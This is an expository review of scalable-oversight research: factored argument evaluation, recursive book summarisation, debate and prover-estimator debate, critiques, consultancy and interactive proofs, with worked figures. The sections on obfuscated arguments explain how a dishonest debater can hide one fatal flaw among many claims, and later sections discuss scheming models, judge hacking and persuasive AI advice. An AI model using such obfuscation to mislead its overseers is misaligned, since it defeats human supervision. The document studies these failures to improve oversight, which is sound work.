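In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought broke arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews into steps. An "expert" (someone who had read the whole review) wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", and had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

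The judges did not see the review, and they judged one step at a time. Some assumed that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true. Others read one subclaim, with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. When their answers were combined, the whole argument failed if any step failed.

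Ought made three versions of every argument. Judges saw the claim alone in the first (a tree of depth zero) and the claim with quotations in the second (depth one). The third put subclaims between the claim and the quotations (depth two) and had 4.2 steps on average. The main analysis covers 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% that it was true, both for true claims and for false ones. When they had to choose between true and false, they classified 20 of 51 claims correctly. Judges did better in the other two versions.

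| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These accuracies are inflated. To decide whether a step had passed, Ought compared a certain percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold. It chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each version, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of acceptances correct. That choice alone raised accuracy on the bare claims from chance to 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

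With other settings, accuracy for the version with subclaims fell to 59% when Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. The best setting used the first percentile and a threshold of 23%, so the most doubtful judge of each step practically decided whether it was accepted. This worked because judges disagreed widely and tended to believe claims, with average estimates usually above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false.

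Ought acknowledged the other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims and arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and looked for claims that suited a tree of depth two. Some judges evaluated several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgements when people reported that this had given them extra context. Judges who weighed subclaims could also see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for judges at depth one. Even with that advantage, depth two was not clearly better than depth one. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that people who see just a fragment can detect some bad arguments. It doesn't show that more splitting leads to better verdicts, which decomposition would need for harder questions.

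### How small errors add up

Ought's best rule still rejected 14 of 24 true claims, although the arguments were short. Longer arguments make this problem worse. Suppose that judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, that their mistakes are independent, and that rejecting one step means rejecting the whole argument. The probability that they accept a sound argument with n steps is then 0.95ⁿ. For 15 steps this is 0.463, so they would reject a sound argument about 54% of the time.

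The obvious remedy is to accept an argument even if judges reject one or two of its steps, but this would also let more flawed arguments through. Suppose an argument has 14 sound steps and one fatal flaw, and judges reject the flawed step 80% of the time and each sound step 5% of the time. Under the strict rule, this argument is accepted only if judges miss the flaw and accept every sound step, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 10%.

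| Rejections forgiven | Sound arguments rejected | Flawed arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 10% |
| One | 17% | 56% |
| Two | 4% | 87% |

Forgiving a single rejection lets through more than half of the flawed arguments, because the forgiven rejection is often the one that mattered.

Using more judges per step would be a better remedy if their errors were independent. With three judges voting on each step, the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound step falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of catching the flaw rises from 80% to 90%. The strict rule then rejects about 10% of sound arguments and accepts about 9% of flawed ones, but it requires 45 judgements instead of 15. Majority voting makes the flaw less likely to be caught if most judges would miss it, as Ought's generally trusting judges might have.

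### Books the judges had not read

Wu and colleagues used decomposition to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Software cut each book into passages, the model summarised them, and then it summarised groups of those summaries until one remained. People supervised the model by comparing two summaries of whatever it had been given, either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they could judge a summary of a long stretch of the book without reading the stretch itself. Having someone read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

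For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15% scored five. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and many read like a list of events.

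Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. An omission near the bottom can't be repaired higher up, where neither the model nor the judge sees the original text, so the final summary accumulates mistakes from every level. Judgements from the entire tree did not produce a better model than judgements from only the first branch. The study shows that judging in parts can make supervision practical. It did not compare its model with one trained on verdicts about whole books, so it can't show whether the verdicts on parts were as good.

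### What the judge loses by seeing only a part

Direct questions often fail because the judge lacks context, and decomposition deliberately removes context. Some of the harm shows in Ought's results, where nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed under the rule that used the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold.

In eight of the nine false claims, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and a quotation can't show that the review lacks something.

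Other quotations misled judges because they were taken out of context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, backed by quotations describing the characters as "rich kids" and "brats". The full review shows that they are immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The clues to their ages are scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal could be only 200 characters long.

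Some true claims also failed. In six of the 12 that did, context was lost because the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree. For example, a review may spend a paragraph describing scenes that together make the film sound good, without any sentence that says so. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments also contributed substantially to eight of the 12 failures, and better quality control could have prevented some of those.

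Wu and colleagues' model made a similar mistake with *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Small signs of growing love or resentment are even harder to preserve, because each may be too minor to include in a chapter's summary, even though together they are a main theme of the book.

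Splitting a judgement into criteria can have the same effect, even when the judge sees the entire object. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes checklists for pictures of objects such as guide canes and braille notetakers, based on discussions with people from the communities concerned. A researcher on the team who had not taken part in those discussions then applied the checklists. The researcher's labels matched another annotator's well for the notetaker (an agreement of 0.88) but less well for the cane (0.64). The researcher read one criterion as forbidding all embellishment, which was stricter than its designer had intended. This is only one person's experience, but it illustrates that a short criterion may depend on knowledge that its wording does not convey.

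None of these studies measures how much losing context harms judgement overall. To measure that, Ought would have needed another group of judges who read the whole argument at once. Its judges of bare claims had even less context than the others, so comparing them shows the benefit of adding evidence but doesn't measure the effect of dividing up the argument.

Decomposition can also let people see the whole question while answering only some of its parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests this with subtask delegation, in which GPT-5-mini splits a question into parts, answers each one and gives a confidence score. People see the full breakdown and answer the parts where the score is below 0.8. They may also overrule the model's other answers, and the model then combines everything into a final answer. This keeps the context and saves effort, but the model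 directs people's attention. If it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, or leaves out an important part, a person has to notice without being prompted.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Debate can also use decomposition, so the judge does not have to check every part. One debater splits its argument into steps, the opponent picks the step it considers wrong, and the first debater splits that step again. If each split produces two halves, ten choices narrow an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step.

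*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. An opposing system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the calculation, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. When the first system cites the library's documentation, the opponent replies that the live program uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

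This works if the opponent knows where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the opponent did not know. The questions came from physics, and the judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters learned to build long arguments containing a fatal error that neither side could find, though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

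Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to factor this one. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the honest debater still has to guess at every stage.

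The trick also works outside number theory. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a related statement A that could easily be either true or false, then asserts both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. So exactly one assertion is wrong, and an opponent who is unsure about A cannot tell which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 small claims, one of which is false. A judge who checked 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

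Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because honest arguments are often long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. With less than half of each argument tree expanded, they already had around 30 claims, many of which could have undermined the conclusion if wrong. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater says about an obfuscated one. The honest debater may recognise the obfuscated argument as suspicious, but often from an expert's feel for how to approach a problem, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

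As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They did not report how often these arguments fooled judges, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so a better opponent might have found some of them. The same problem could arise in iterated amplification, since a model could split a question into parts it can't answer, and the resulting tree might look just like a good one.

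### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

One response to this problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024), does this. For the program, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument that is short for an AI system can be too long to write out in a form people can judge.

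Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but no longer requires the opponent to find the error. It has two unequal roles:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that the claim is true, and probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the last one directly.

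The prover is more likely to receive a small initial reward the better its answer agrees with the estimator's opening probability. After that, it gains points only by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and loses points when it predicts the wrong direction. In the early rounds, an error is an inconsistency between the estimator's probabilities for a claim and for its subclaims, and in the last round it is a difference between the estimator's probability and the person's verdict. Whatever one side gains the other loses, and the number of points at stake rises with each round.

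Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a number is prime and makes five subclaims, one for each of five ranges of possible factors, that the range contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor. The estimator knows from a quick test that the number is not prime. It replies that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range and says that 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 points four times in five and loses 0.8 points otherwise. Its average gain is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, even though the estimator has not found the factor.

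However, a dishonest estimator can use the same reply against a true claim. If an honest argument needs all five of its subclaims, the estimator can say that one must be false and give each an 80% chance of being true. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 20 percentage points off on each subclaim, so the honest prover can show only a small error in any one of them. The rising stakes compensate for this up to a limit set in advance, but arguments more fragile than that limit fail.

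Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the limit with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε. A chain of five necessary steps has a ρ of 5, since a 20% chance of error in each step could make failure certain, and a chain of 100 has a ρ of 100. An argument is much more stable when its evidence overlaps. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The prover's guaranteed minimum reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the tree, so when ρ is high, a few levels reduce the guarantee to almost nothing.

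Stability is needed only to get true answers accepted. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is safer than accepting a false one. The original preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and a version dated July 2026 corrects this.

The guarantee also assumes that the honest prover can answer every subclaim that may come up, and that the two sides have similar knowledge and computing power. An estimator might not be able to defend itself against a much stronger model. The estimator's workload also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims. The person at the end also has to judge correctly. In a reply to comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, Irving accepted that a systematic human bias could break the scheme.

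Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, because the difficulty there was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects all fragile arguments rejects the honest ones too. She thought it plausible that honest debaters in her experiments could have built sturdier arguments by using independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her assessment and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

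*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the first attempt to train models with the protocol, does little to settle this. It used models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without steady improvement, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. The prover's subclaims were often barely related to the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but models this small may have been unable to split a question sensibly. The trees were also shallow, and the experiment included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

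### Parts that stay hard and parts that fail together

Even a protocol that worked as designed would need parts that people can judge and a sound way to combine them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that important questions always have both. Their co-author Irving helped design prover-estimator debate. The paper's example is a future in which AI systems do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe, and someone has to combine the results into one estimate of the risk.

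Some of the parts would still require judgement. One might be how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, shows about a much larger one. Experts could disagree about this, and splitting the question further would not turn it into a fact anyone can look up, such as a version number. Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful if people judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they say how often that is true is an open question.

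Their second objection applies even if every part is judged well. Suppose ten papers each find no sign that a model is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose also that a safe model would always produce this result and a scheming one would produce it half the time. If we start from even odds and treat the papers as independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, and so would have found no sign of scheming either way, the chance that the model is scheming is about 9%. A judge who saw only one paper could not have discovered that the assumption was shared, because that requires comparing the papers.

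This also makes stable arguments harder to find. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. They leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim can reliably tell if the pieces are independent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new protocols on non-experts, using questions that experts can already answer and that involve correlated evidence.

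## Do critiques or a single adviser help the judge as much as a debate?

Debate and decomposition take many steps, and each step can go wrong. A judge might get most of the benefit from something simpler, such as a critique, a single adviser or a short argument for each answer.

Only a debate lets each side respond to the other. With a critique, nobody answers the objections. A single adviser can leave out facts that hurt its case, and sides that write their arguments separately may not address each other's points.

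### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using language models much weaker than today's. They trained the models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique correctly gave the setting as a video game.

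People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they could read the model's critiques. This count could rise just because the model pointed out trivial flaws. A second test is more convincing, because it used summaries that people had written to be misleading, and the writers had recorded the flaw in each. Readers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often than readers without them.

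Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own work. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to write critiques was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may therefore be able to detect a wrong answer without being able to explain to the judge what is wrong with it.

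*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) compared code reviews written by people and by models, using programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The people were contractors of the kind who rated ChatGPT's output, and they spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained to write critiques, caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed most of the difference to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the tasks.

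False alarms matter as well as the number of flaws found, since a critic that objected to every line would find every bug. Because their model had to critique even perfect summaries, Saunders and colleagues also trained it to estimate whether a summary had any flaws and whether a critique was valid. Developers could use these estimates to hold back bad critiques.

Suppose that 10 of 100 programs contain a bug. A critic correctly describes 8 of the bugs but also reports a false one in 30 of the 90 bug-free programs, so only 8 of its 38 reports are real. A reviewer who can test each report by running the program loses some time on the 30 false ones, but a reviewer who has to trust the critic will reject 30 bug-free programs along with the 8 that have bugs.

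### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of help on a job that human raters already do. People checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker also rated each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

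| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people, unaided | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people taking the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| AI, with people taking those sentences and seeing its evidence | 91.3% |

People took over the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, and unaided people judged 71.3% correctly. If people rated the same sentences with the AI's evidence, the totals imply that their accuracy rose to about 85%. The gain from dividing the work is probably a little exaggerated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

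Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of help. Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on the AI too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

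As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A single session with new raters may therefore make an aid look more useful than it would be over months of use.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

In the studies of assigned consultancy, a judge had no reason to expect the adviser to be right, but people who supervise a real AI system usually know that it has a good record. Recchia and colleagues put judges in that position with a form of open consultancy, in which the AI gave its own answer. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its answers were actually right 75% of the time.

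In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions, one each on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, and answered again. Half also received an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| After questioning the AI | 69% |
| After seeing both arguments and questioning the AI | 73% |
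| Always accepting the AI's answer | 75% |

The arguments did not significantly improve participants' performance overall. Participants without the arguments did significantly worse than the AI alone (p = .003), while participants with them did about as well as the AI (p = .37).

The arguments did make people less ready to follow the AI. On average, the conversation multiplied participants' odds on the AI's answer by about 2.9 with the arguments and 5.0 without them. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. When the AI was wrong, participants who had seen both arguments were more accurate (p < .001), though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges. Adding an opponent to open consultancy did not consistently help overall, but it helped when the adviser was wrong. In their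 study it also made judges less accurate when the adviser was right, which Recchia and colleagues did not find.

Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which means they also rejected about 100 of the AI's 576 right answers. Their judgement was better than accepting every AI answer only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

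Many of the 72 successes are weak evidence that people can catch errors. In 20 of them, the AI switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions, combined useful information from different replies, or did both. Contradictions are a helpful clue when the adviser is confused, but a capable liar or a consistently mistaken model could give wrong answers without contradicting itself.

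Seeing both arguments also made participants' stated confidence less accurate, with an average squared error about 14% higher than in the other group. Recchia and colleagues think this is because the other group trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right. The difference might disappear with a less reliable adviser.

### More research, more confidence

The second study gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. Participants gave an initial probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final verdict. Half of them also received six AI-written research questions meant to help them check the answer, such as what a Lojban word means.

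The research questions didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without (p = .19). Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = .027). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who were offered $15 for each correct answer and had somewhat different instructions. The questions may have failed to help partly because they were poor. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

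Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and participants' written explanations offer some support. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others treated the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation.

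However, some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose research uncovers a contradiction in 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 5% of those where it is right. A person who starts out 75% confident that the AI is right and finds no contradiction should become about 83% confident. This will happen in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong, even if the person reasons correctly. To measure the bias, researchers would need to show that confidence rose more than the evidence justified, or that seeing the AI's answer changed how people searched.

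Seeing the AI's answer may have mattered. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73% accuracy, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A simple improvement may be to have people do their research before they see the AI's answer. If a person who is right 73% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 62% of two-choice questions and be right on 89% of those. Their disagreements would show which questions needed more work. A person who sees the AI's answer first is likely to agree with it more often, which makes agreement less informative.

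### Why the earlier gains may shrink

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants beat both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that study. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

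People probably asked more about harder questions, so the long conversations may not have caused the mistakes. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy could be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detected a mistake in the model's reasoning.

By a rough calculation, the strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Unaided participants got 57.2% right with four choices per question. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 43%, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 is about 0.572. The model also got 57.2% right when asked plainly. If participants had accepted its answer whenever they didn't know the answer themselves, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The calculation assumes that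 people recognise what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know, so the close match is partly luck.

The same model shows why the benefit shrinks. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the AI is right on a share *b* of all questions, the team's advantage over the AI is

k + (1 − k) × b − b = k × (1 − b).

For a person who knows 30% of the answers, the advantage is 12 points when the AI is right 60% of the time but only 3 points when it is right 90% of the time. Even 3 points is optimistic, because it assumes that the person still knows 30% of the answers the AI gets wrong. As AI systems learn what most people know, their remaining mistakes will increasingly be on questions where people can't help.

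The strategy doesn't explain all of the earlier study's results. In the timed reading task, where participants also beat the model, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. The five-minute limit kept participants from knowing most of the answers, so their gain may have come from actually checking what the model said. They could search the story for the model's quotations, whereas participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study had no outside source.

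### A conversation with an adviser as a proof

A judge who talks to a single adviser might do better with a fixed rule for what counts as evidence. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) borrow such a rule from computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions that the prover can't predict. In the paper, the AI is the prover and a person is the verifier.

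The claim stays fixed throughout the conversation. In each round, the person chooses a check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Explanations can help the person decide what to look at next, but they don't count towards acceptance, however convincing they are.

Two kinds of error limit what a passed check proves. A false claim may pass even when the person carries out the check correctly, with a probability of at most *q*. The person may also carry out the check wrongly. If they do it correctly with a probability of at least *c*, the check exposes a false claim at least c × (1 − q) of the time. The chance of accepting a false claim after *n* checks is therefore at most

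[1 − c × (1 − q)]ⁿ.

A true claim can also be rejected if the person makes a mistake or the AI gives an inadequate reply. If the AI replies adequately with probability at least *a*, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (a × c)ⁿ.

Suppose the AI multiplies two matrices, which are grids of numbers written here row by row with a semicolon between rows. It claims that [1 2; 3 4] times [5 6; 7 8] equals [19 22; 43 51], but the last number should be 50. The person can check this without repeating the whole multiplication by picking a random list of zeros and ones and multiplying both sides of the claim by it. With the list (0, 1), the second matrix gives (6, 8), and multiplying that by the first gives (22, 50). The AI's matrix gives (22, 51), so the claim is wrong. The list (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't, so *q* is one half. For matrices of any size, at least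 half of the possible lists expose a wrong answer, and a check takes much less work than the full multiplication when the matrices are large.

If *a* and *c* are both 0.99, the limits are as follows.

| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 86.9% |

A person who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones would need exactly five checks, because fewer would let through too many false claims and more would reject too many true ones. This is the same trade-off as in Ought's arguments, where each extra step gave a sound argument another chance to fail.

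The method works badly when a single check is unlikely to find the error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, only one of which may be broken. Checking one requirement at random misses the problem 99% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so going through all 100 requirements once would be more sensible.

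The limit on false acceptance holds even if the AI is dishonest, but somebody has to establish *q* and *c* for each task. The value of *c* is harder to establish because it must hold even when the AI presents accurate records in a confusing way. Nobody has yet tested the method on people. The paper's experiments used language models in both roles and did not include the prescribed checks.

### Where an opponent adds something

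A critique is enough when the judge can confirm the flaw it points out. If a critic says that a program crashes when given an empty file, the judge can run it on one, and the program's author doesn't need to reply. A defender becomes useful when the critic's objection could mislead the judge. For example, a critic might say that a drug trial was too small, and a layperson may not know whether that matters. The defender could point out that the effect was large enough for a small trial to detect.

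For factual claims with public sources, Jain and colleagues' results favour giving raters the evidence without a verdict. This works when a search finds the relevant passage and the rater can understand it. Recchia and colleagues' participants could search the whole web, but 20 minutes was often too short to find evidence against what GPT-4 said about surgery or law. An opponent that knew the subject could have pointed them to that evidence, although the study did not test this.

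A single adviser is enough when the judge can choose checks that the adviser can't influence, as with the matrices. It is a poor choice when the judge wouldn't think to ask about the decisive evidence, such as the planted invoice in "The Cool War". A critic might also have mentioned the invoice, so that example shows the value of a second source but not of a full debate.

We don't yet know from the human studies how much a full debate adds. In the studies where debate beat a single adviser, the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In March 2026, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which any scheme had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser. Their first study comes closest to showing what an opponent could add, and there the benefit appeared only in the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong. A supervisor who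 cares mainly about those cases has a reason to get a second argument, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

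## Do the findings hold for AI judges and for debaters trained to win?

The human studies differ from the intended use of debate in two ways. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so a model would have to judge most of the debates. The debaters would also be trained to win, whereas those in the human studies were people or models instructed to argue.

Even a small training run needs many verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school mathematics problems. A judge scored 64 answers at every step for at least 150 steps, which makes at least 9,600 verdicts. Khan and colleagues' human judges took nine minutes per verdict. At that pace, one person would need at least 1,440 hours.

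### Judges that are too weak, and judges with nothing to learn

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of schemes with model judges in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and the consultant, and four models were the judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. How debate compared with asking a direct question depended on the judge and the task.

| Judge | Debate against a direct question, text hidden | Debate against a direct question, nothing hidden |
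|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = .10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The last column leaves out questions about images, where debate made no significant difference.

Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so when nothing was hidden from the judge, the debaters knew nothing that it didn't. Only the two middle judges resemble a supervisor who is weaker than the system but able to understand it. Debate helped them little or not at all unless the debaters had a text to quote from.

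Kenton and colleagues suspect that training is partly the cause, because developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help and often lowered accuracy. A weak judge that works through the problem on its own may make less use of better reasoning in the transcript. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found and mainly on the tasks with a hidden text.

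### When is a critic worth listening to?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model wrote a program or solved a puzzle about patterns in grids. A copy of that model, the critic, then labelled the answer right or wrong and gave reasons. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether to accept the answer. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

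The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all is 70% accurate. But its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

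| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
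| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first pair has two values, one for each wording of the judge's instructions. The last column shows the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when reading the answer alone, and the judge has to check the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it.

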